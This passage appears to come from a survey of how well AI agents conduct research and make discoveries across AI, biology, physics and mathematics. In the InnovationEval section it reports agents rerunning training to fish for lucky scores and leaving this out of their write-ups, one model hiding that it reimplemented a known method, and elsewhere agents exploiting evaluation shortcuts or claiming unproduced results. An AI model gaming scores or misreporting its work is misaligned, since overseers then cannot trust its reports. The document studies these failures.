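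Kirgis and colleagues mention a concurrent study with a similar design, *Real science is harder than benchmarks* by Ahmed and colleagues (2026). In that study, specialised research agents work on questions from the natural sciences, and experts compare the agents' papers with published originals. These experts did not write the originals, so they have less reason to favour them. But the published originals may be in the agents' training data or on the web, a problem that shadow evaluations avoid.

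### Can an agent match a human invention?

InnovationEval, the Epoch AI test behind Owen's negative answer on automating AI research, depends less on a grader's taste. An agent has to invent a training method, and the test compares the improvement with that of a method people had recently invented.

The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Suppose a model writes a 40-line program that crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole program a single low reward, which doesn't indicate which line was wrong. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again with feedback, such as the error message, and recalculates how likely each word is. At the faulty line, its predictions should shift towards a correct version. Training then pushes the model to make those better predictions without the feedback.

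Owen gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each, the equivalent of running one GPU for 125 days. They had no internet access. Each had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one, and its score was the share of SDPO's gain that it achieved:

(agent's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, Sol's method would have scored 53.5. But it made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from luck. When Owen compared methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from luck, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

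The luck came from repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which the agents did when they could not make progress. According to Owen, the transcripts show that both agents knew the higher scores would be misleading. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

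This contrasts with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and the agents readily abandoned attractive claims. The models and scaffolds differed, but the difference in goals may matter more. An InnovationEval agent had to beat a score, so a lucky run helped it. In the shadow evaluations, an honest negative result could still become a paper, and the main agent had instructions to check its assistants' work.

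### Models that already knew the answer

Several stronger models came out before Owen finished the write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. The test could no longer measure whether they could invent something comparable, only whether they could carry out a known idea.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. It presented another change as its main contribution, though that change added little to its score. Owen also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

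Part of the shortfall may reflect an unfair comparison. SDPO's inventors had presumably tuned their method carefully, and people who reimplement a published method often fail to reach its reported score. SDPO is also a high standard for a first attempt, because it succeeded and was published, while many human projects of similar size produce nothing useful. A human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also have ended up near zero. Owen's result shows only that the agents did not match one good human invention, not that they are worse than a typical researcher.

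Another reason for caution about Fable 5 is that Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main test. If Epoch AI tested a version with the same limits, the result understates what the underlying model could do, though this would not explain Sol's failure.

A larger sample supports the finding that agents seldom invent new methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research and development tasks, each the best of three attempts by a model on a task. Only three (1.2%) used an approach that clearly went beyond established ones, while 16 (6.3%), half of them from GPT-5.5, exploited a shortcut in the evaluation. The new approaches did not come mainly from the highest-scoring models, so higher scores did not indicate more originality. However, these were optimization tasks, for which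 a well-chosen combination of known techniques is often sensible.

### Newer models as designers of experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence against a pessimistic reading. It measures a skill that the shadow-evaluation agents lacked, experimental research taste, meaning how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model under test plans each experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to do next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so better programmers have no advantage.

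Sherburn compares models with human experts by how much experimental computation they need to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts, so it needed about 43% as much computation. Each run also cost about a thirtieth as much. The multiplier is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is slightly above the expert level.

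Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the shadow evaluations, and progress between the two may have been fast. Sherburn estimates that the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The scores themselves doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both can be true when extra computation brings only small gains. If doubling the computation raises a score by one point, a two-point improvement in a model is equivalent to quadrupling the computation. Whether progress has sped up therefore depends on whether a laboratory is limited by computation or by the quality of the final result.

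TasteVal supplies the research problem and a measure of success. In the open-ended projects, the persona agent had to decide what would count as an interesting trait, and the TabPFN agent had to recognise that it did not have enough evidence for its conclusion. A model that designs efficient experiments should waste less of its budget on an open-ended project, but it could still choose a question whose answer would not be useful.

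## Results in biology, chemistry and physics

Testing an idea in biology or chemistry, unlike in most AI research, usually requires growing cells, making a protein or running an instrument. In the best-known cases involving agents, people chose the problem and did the laboratory work, while agents chose the methods or proposed the hypothesis. Agents look less capable in tests that count failures as well as successes, except in theoretical physics.

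### Nanobodies from a team of agents

Kyle Swanson and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, published the Virtual Lab in 2025. It resembles Agent Laboratory, with GPT-4o playing a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic, who hold meetings and write code. The human researchers chose the problem, which was to design antibodies or nanobodies that bind to a recent variant of the COVID-19 virus. (A nanobody is a small antibody fragment.)

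The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from scratch. They also chose the software: a protein language model to suggest mutations, a version of AlphaFold to predict how each mutant would fit against the virus, and Rosetta to estimate how tightly it would bind. After several rounds of mutation, this pipeline produced 92 designs.

Scientists at the Biohub then made and tested the proteins. Two proteins bound better to recent variants than the nanobodies they came from, and still bound strongly to the original virus. Their sequences were new, although the starting nanobodies and all three programs already existed. The tests measured binding, which does not necessarily stop an infection.

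The researchers wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, but word count is a poor measure of their contribution because a single sentence can set the target. No human team attempted the same design problem, so the project doesn't show whether the agents chose a better pipeline than a computational biologist would have.

### A hypothesis that biologists had already tested

Google's AI co-scientist, from 2025, proposes hypotheses for people to test. Its agents generate ideas from the literature, criticise them and compare them in pairs. The winner of each comparison gains rating points, as in chess, and the system develops the highest-rated ideas further.

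In the co-scientist's most famous case, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. They asked how one family of DNA elements, which spread between bacteria in virus-like particles, reaches so many species. Their experiments had shown that these elements build their own particle heads but take tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a new tail gives access to new hosts. After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first.

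This test was similar to a shadow evaluation, but it used a single question, chosen by people who already knew that it had an interesting answer. The answer was also closer to the existing literature than early reports suggested. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the biologists had published a paper in 2023 showing that these elements take tails, and that the system had access to it. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of other species. The biologists had missed this useful inference for some time, but only their experiments showed that it was correct.

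In another case, Gary Peltz's group at Stanford used the system to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, or scarring. It suggested three kinds of drug target, and drugs against two of them reduced signs of fibrosis in small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue. Because the experiment came after the suggestion this time, it is better evidence of a useful prediction, though many drugs that work in such tissue fail in patients. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes a later extension of the co-scientist that reportedly made an autonomous discovery in a computational application. It also notes that the system is closed-source, so outsiders cannot rerun it and count its failures.

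### Who found the CRISPR-like system?

Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. It turned out to be part of an immune system and now underlies gene editing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find with some similar features, from a biology group the company had formed that spring.

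Perfil (2026) reports in *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* that about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences for 21 hours and found an enzyme system in the DNA of certain viruses. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. People then tested the system in the laboratory. Bassi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that nobody yet knows what the system does, so it may have no use.

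Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the find was new. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his claim that unpublished work from his doctorate had already described the pattern. The researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

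In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

If the Copenhagen records are as Mestre describes, Claude was not the first to find the system, but it could still have found it independently. Whether it did depends on what the agents were told and what the model already knew. The full prompts and logs would show most of what the agents were told.

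### A campaign that counted its misses

Another Anthropic project is more informative because the number of attempts is known. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, describes how two Claude models designed binders using existing protein-design software. Binders are small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models worked from a long prompt and that two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs.

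Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound their targets, and that 14 of the 15 targets got at least one binder. The success rate per design was 27%, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. This rate is more useful than the number of targets with a binder because, with an average of 88 designs per target, even a method that worked 5% of the time would usually find a binder, provided that designs for the same target did not all fail together.

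A Claude model had a 40% success rate in designing protein binders for one target, RBX1, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. These rates don't directly compare Claude with experts, because competition entrants can vary greatly in skill and Claude may have had better software. A fair comparison would give protein engineers the same programs, targets and number of designs.

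Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 analysed the identity and purity of compounds in about 20 minutes, given a contract laboratory's raw instrument files and a two-sentence prompt. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. This could save chemists a lot of time, but in this case the chemists had already decided what to make and measure.

### What one success can prove

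A case report can prove that something is possible. If an agent-designed protein binds in an independent laboratory, then agents can design a protein that binds, however many other attempts fail. This matters when someone argues that language models can only repeat published results.

A case report cannot show how often a system succeeds. The Virtual Lab and co-scientist reports do not list every problem anyone tried, so a reader can't tell whether the usual project succeeds. A case report also can't show what people would have done without the system. The CRISPR-like case is unusual in offering a clue about that. If Mestre is right, a few people had found the same thing years earlier without the 950 agents.

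### Repeating research from its raw data

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, counts failures as well as successes. It has 40 tasks across ten fields, and each task is based on a published paper. An agent gets the research question, raw data and some related literature, but not the paper. It must design the analysis, run it and write a report. In one task, described by Xu (2026), the agent has to combine 233 datasets from 35 teams to estimate how much ice the world's glaciers have lost.

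Experts break each paper into its main findings and give each a weight. A language model, GPT-5.1, then scores the agent's report on each finding. A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as good as the paper's, and a higher score means it is better. For example, an agent that scores 50, 30 and 0 on findings with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets an overall score of 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 19.

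The best agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. It did best in physics (32.3) and astronomy (30.2), and did very badly in chemistry (9.3) and neuroscience (5.5). Its reports looked much better than they were, scoring 76 out of 100 for professionalism.

One physics task was about a quantum computer running random circuits, whose output becomes less accurate as the circuits get longer. The top-scoring agent found this trend and got 47 of the 50 points for matching that part of the paper. But it scored 27 overall because it left out most of the checks that made the original result convincing, including a model of how errors build up.

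A score of 21.5 does not mean that agents are less than half as good as scientists, because the original paper gets 50 by definition and no second human team did the tasks. Such a team might also lose points for choosing a different analysis. The scoring is supposed to allow for good alternatives, but the most common error was an experimental design that did not match the paper's, and some of those designs may have been reasonable.

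Newer models have improved the results only slightly so far. With the same simple scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 19.9, Opus 4.7 scored 20.7, and Opus 4.8 scored 21.1 in June 2026. Qiushi Engine, from Zhejiang University, has since overtaken Claude Code on the leaderboard but cannot yet reliably make new discoveries, according to Bela in *Chinese AI agent Qiushi Engine outperforms Anthropic’s Claude Code in autonomous research*. Terminal-Bench's science benchmark of 70 research workflows includes some later models. The best of them completed 33% of the workflows in the mathematical sciences, and the models in second place in engineering completed 15%. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are newer than all of these and could do considerably better.

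### Looking for the mistake in 800 runs

AutoResearchEval is a set of 100 tasks from published science, designed to find out where research goes wrong. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on every task. In 70 of the tasks, the agent has no numerical measure of whether it is getting closer to an answer.

Human experts read complete runs, including the code and logs, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. For example, an agent might claim a result its code did not produce, or describe a method it never ran. A separate judging agent then looked for the same patterns in all 800 runs. On a sample of 50, it found 81% of the failures experts had marked, compared with 64% for a model that read only the transcript.

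Fei and colleagues conclude that the agents share one underlying weakness: they don't check their claims against their findings and revise the claims that fail. They blame the models more than the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. The experiment gives little support for that distinction, since six of the eight combinations used Claude Code and no model ran in more than one scaffold. All eight could share a scaffold problem, such as never forcing the agent to compare its report with its data. People also make many of these mistakes, and the study has no human runs for comparison.

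### Better results from a society of agents

Du and Chung's system, Station, suggests that scaffolds can matter a lot. Six agents running on three models pursue their own projects and publish papers for each other to read, rather like the laboratories in AgentRxiv. Each agent must propose a research direction to a supervisor agent and stick to it for a set time. It must also periodically stop to consider whether a human researcher would find its work interesting.

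Du and Chung tested Station on five questions, all about AI systems. They took three of the questions from recent conference papers, withheld the papers' findings, and divided those findings into 10 to 12 parts. Station recovered 62.7% of the parts on average, while OpenAI's multi-agent version of Codex recovered 15.4% and the second version of The AI Scientist recovered at most 20.6%. All three systems had the same total time for experiments.

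Some of these papers may have been in the models' training data, since the oldest is from early 2025. But that alone cannot explain Station's lead, because the other systems used the same models. The supervisor and the pauses for reflection explain only part of the lead. On one question, Station scored 75.8% with both and 57.9% without them.

Station mostly missed the deeper explanations. On a question about a program that had learned to solve box-pushing puzzles, its agents found signs that the program plans ahead but did not discover that it plans from both ends at once. For the other two questions, which had no reference paper, Du and Chung picked out promising findings by hand, and some of these matched papers that human researchers released later. These are again case reports, with one run per question.

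### Forty-nine physics problems out of fifty

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 unpublished problems that physicists contributed from current research. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 for an average of $2.33 each, and Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, each model solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, so the models seem to have memorised much of the physics literature.

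One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, roughly the moment when its radiation stops gaining entropy. An earlier paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions, but this problem is in four. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, correctly handling the endpoints, where the equations become singular. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two weaker agents found the paper but used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

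The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and it depends partly on a loose reading of the question.

Each agent ran only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 89%. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked. Neither issue changes the main finding that a general-purpose agent can now do difficult calculations across more areas of physics than any one physicist knows.

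### Why one score is 98% and another is 21.5

The models explain part of the difference, since Astra came out months after the agents in ResearchClawBench. Running Astra on both tests would show how much. The tests also require different work. In TheoPhysEval, a physicist has already decided what to calculate and made sure that each problem has a single answer. In ResearchClawBench, the agent must decide how to process the data, what to compare it with and which checks are necessary. Most of its failures were in these decisions, and crashes were a minor problem.

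Small failures also compound in long projects. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had their system carry out 40 AI experiments with detailed instructions. It met 82% of the requirements but completed only 4 of the 40 experiments (10%) in full. If failures were independent, the expected rate would be about 8%, since the average experiment had 12.7 requirements and 0.82^12.7 ≈ 0.08. A physics calculation also has many steps, but a wrong step often produces a result that looks wrong, so the agent has a chance to fix it, whereas a missing control experiment produces no such warning.

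Chandra and colleagues think this also explains why agents have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they have solved major problems in mathematics. A physicist usually has to construct a theory and ask a good question about it before there is anything to calculate. If the calculation turns out to be too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In the physicists' experience, agents are poor at this and tend to suggest new problems full of uninteresting detail. The physicists acknowledge that this is an impression and that they have not measured it.

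### Weeks in the laboratory

None of these tests includes physical experiments, a stage of research that more computation often cannot shorten. ResearchClawBench uses existing data, and Fei and colleagues excluded papers based only on laboratory work.

Suppose a round of protein design takes four weeks at the computer and six in the laboratory. If an agent cuts the computer work to a day, the round still takes just over six weeks, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Making the agent a thousand times faster would save less than one more day. According to The Next Web, laboratory testing of binders still takes weeks.

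Better predictions also waste fewer samples. At a 12% success rate, a laboratory needs to make about 83 designs to get ten binders, while at Claude's 27% it needs about 37. Laboratories can also test many designs at once, and robots can run experiments overnight. These changes make each round of experiments cheaper and more productive, but they don't shorten the time cells take to grow.

Medical trials have a stricter limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug lowers a one-year death rate from 10% to 8%, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group and must wait a year after the last patient joins. An agent could suggest a drug with a larger effect, which a smaller trial could detect, but it could not establish in advance that the drug was safe.

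Anthropic notes that most of the recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. Checking has been slower for its CRISPR-like system. The agents searched the sequences in less than a day, but two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's scientists were still running laboratory tests to find out what the enzymes do.

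## Solved mathematics problems and the public rate of discovery

Mathematical results can be checked without growing cells or making proteins, because a person or a program can go through a proof line by line. An open problem has no known solution for a model to memorise, and a correct proof is valid however many attempts it took. Models already solve nearly all of the MATH-500 benchmark, but there are still plenty of open problems.

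Open problems differ enormously in importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark that sorts unsolved problems into tiers based on mathematicians' opinions. A count of solved problems means little unless readers also know how many the model tried and how much the answers matter.

### Four thousand attempts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all the work of an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so the yield was

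372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

or about one problem in eleven. Not all of these are full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report OpenAI's breakdown as 63% solved in full and 27% solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried.

Partial results can still be large steps. One manuscript listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum number is six or seven.

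The 5.9% score was on problems that specialists had failed to solve. METR's August 2026 study *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that from 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of the 101 entries on a list of open problems by Ben Green, or just under 2% a year. At that pace, they would take about three years to solve 5.9% of the list. The comparison is loose because the two lists may differ in difficulty.

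The yield also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. But the successes include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics, so they were not all on obscure questions.

The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computation cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each problem solved or advanced cost about eleven times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000.

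Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests that people did little of the mathematics, although METR warns that a generic prompt can hide human expertise in choosing problems, training the model and verifying solutions. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objects that without details of the procedure, outsiders can't tell whether the system's ability extends beyond subjects where software can check the answers.

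### What a computer-checked proof establishes

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October. Together these are about 2% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum because four days was too short for anyone to read all 722.

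Errors can spread because the papers build on each other. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 97% chance of being correct, the proof of the final theorem would have about a 91% chance of being sound (0.97³).

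About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, the proof-checking software, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims, stresses the difference between a theorem's statement and its proof. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper.

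Xena's example is a careless translation into Lean of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The translation uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

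For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Removing these cases leaves about 252, or 35% of 722, which may be why Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs at about a third.

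Formal checking also finds mistakes in human work. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

### The Riemann hypothesis and linear programming

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where the zeta function equals zero. These positions limit how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate.

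One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8, which keeps the error in the estimated number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis puts all the relevant zeros at a real part of 1/2 and reduces the error to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. For that count, the weaker error bound is around 10²¹ and the stronger one is around 10¹².

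According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day.

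Few people expected this so soon. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. But people may have been close to a proof without AI. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared his work with colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, AI brought the result forward by much less than the forecasts suggest.

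Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best plan under linear constraints. A factory might use it to find the most profitable mix of products it can make with limited labour and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and a best plan, if there is one, can usually be found at a corner.

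One result is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges of a polytope connects any two of its corners. Algorithms that walk from corner to corner therefore cannot always be fast, so the new algorithm has to work differently. AI solved both problems, which people had posed and studied for decades.

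### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Solved problems used to be a good proxy for discovery because a person who solved a famous one usually had to find a new idea and could then explain it. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Alpöge's proof may contain such ideas, but nobody can easily read it. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked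 the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

Aaronson (2026) replies in *The Mathocalypse* that once mathematicians understand the ideas in OpenAI's papers, they will use them to do new things, some practical. He knows of no direct practical use for the results yet. His reply accepts much of the objection, since the benefits would depend on understanding the ideas, though he adds that people could leave that to AI as well.

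Mathematicians are already gaining some of this understanding. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof within two weeks of its release. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have invited mathematicians to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they say can be hard to follow and lack citations. Even an unreadable proof has some value, because many earlier papers worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those conclusions now hold.

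The objection matters less for AI design. A faster algorithm saves just as much computation when nobody can explain why it works.

### Has discovery as a whole sped up?

Famous successes don't show whether the overall rate of discovery has changed. METR therefore looked for a change around January 2026 in public records from several fields. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in algorithms and optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

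On a graph of cumulative discoveries, the slope is the number of discoveries per year, so an acceleration appears as an upward bend. METR describes its readings of the graphs as very loose. A stricter test would calculate how likely the new count would be by chance if the old rate had continued.

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2025. At that rate, 2026 would have had about 3.6 by 5 August. If disclosures are independent of each other, that count would typically vary by about √3.6, or 1.9. The actual count was 39, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

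| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

Green's list of mathematics problems gives much weaker evidence. At the old rate, about 1.1 solutions would be expected by mid-August, and METR found three, counting one problem that was only half solved. If the rate had not changed, there would still be about an 11% chance of three or more.

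### Seven records that did not bend

METR's optimisation series show record results instead of counts. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train that small model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. From 2019 to 2026, the training time fell by an estimated factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 a year on average (700^(1/7)). Improvement by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and an acceleration would make the line steeper.

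There was little progress from January to August 2025, then regular improvements from September. Progress in 2026 looks like an acceleration when compared with that stall, but not when compared with the whole period. The pace also picked up several months before January 2026, METR's proposed breakpoint. Contributors credited AI in five cases, which account for a fairly small share of the overall gain, though others may have used AI without mentioning it.

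The other six series show no clear acceleration either:

- An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record for training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset by about 23%, which is not unusually large for that competition.
- The chess engine Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace.
- Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. No 2026 release was out yet.
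- MIPLIB, a public library of hard optimisation problems, had its biggest waves of improved solutions in late 2019 and early 2020.
- The Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, has had no new record since October 2023.
- The best proved limit on how fast the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size had barely moved since 2010.

### Publication, spending and secrecy

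The slope of a graph can change without any change in AI's ability to make discoveries. Combinatorics submissions to arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. Dates can also mislead. METR dated solutions to the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős by the year of the cited paper, although the site that tracks them warns against using its records to measure the pace of solutions. METR's count of solutions also rose in 2024, and METR cannot explain why.

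More spending can produce more discoveries even if the tools stay the same. In April, Anthropic pledged up to $100 million of model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 vulnerabilities are marked as involving AI, so the records cannot show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from people searching harder.

The additional discoveries may also matter less on average. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. Attackers sometimes take months or years to use a flaw, so this gap could narrow.

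Secrecy has the opposite effect and can hide an acceleration. AI companies have good reasons not to publish a cheaper way to train a model, and some limit how much their public models can help with such work.

### What has changed since August

METR's account of solved mathematics problems is already out of date. In August, the Poincaré conjecture was the only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that had been solved. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both are also on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems, which includes the search for a linear-programming algorithm of the kind OpenAI found. These three results raise the number of Smale's problems that have been resolved from METR's count of five to at least eight.

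The October release also includes a proof of Erdős's conjecture that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of any length.

One of the seven optimisation series tracks the best proved bound on the matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. The six improvements after 2010 lowered the bound by a total of 0.0024, to 2.371339. A paper in the October release lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. The bound applies to very large matrices and does not by itself speed up the matrix calculations in today's AI models.

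### Why some fields moved and others did not

Ease of checking may explain the difference between fields. An exploit either works or fails, and software can check a formal proof. Translating proofs into Lean has also become much faster. In September, Anthropic reported that a group of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the same task took 30 hours. This made it easier to trust large numbers of new proofs, but AI had already resolved a well-known Erdős conjecture in May, before formalisation became this reliable.

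But quick, automatic checking cannot be the whole explanation. A CIFAR-10 run takes about two seconds and a program can measure the result, yet that record did not fall unusually fast. Among the optimisation series, only the matrix exponent jumped, and it is the only one in which each advance is a theorem. This suggests that current models are particularly good at finding proofs, apart from the advantage of having their answers checked.

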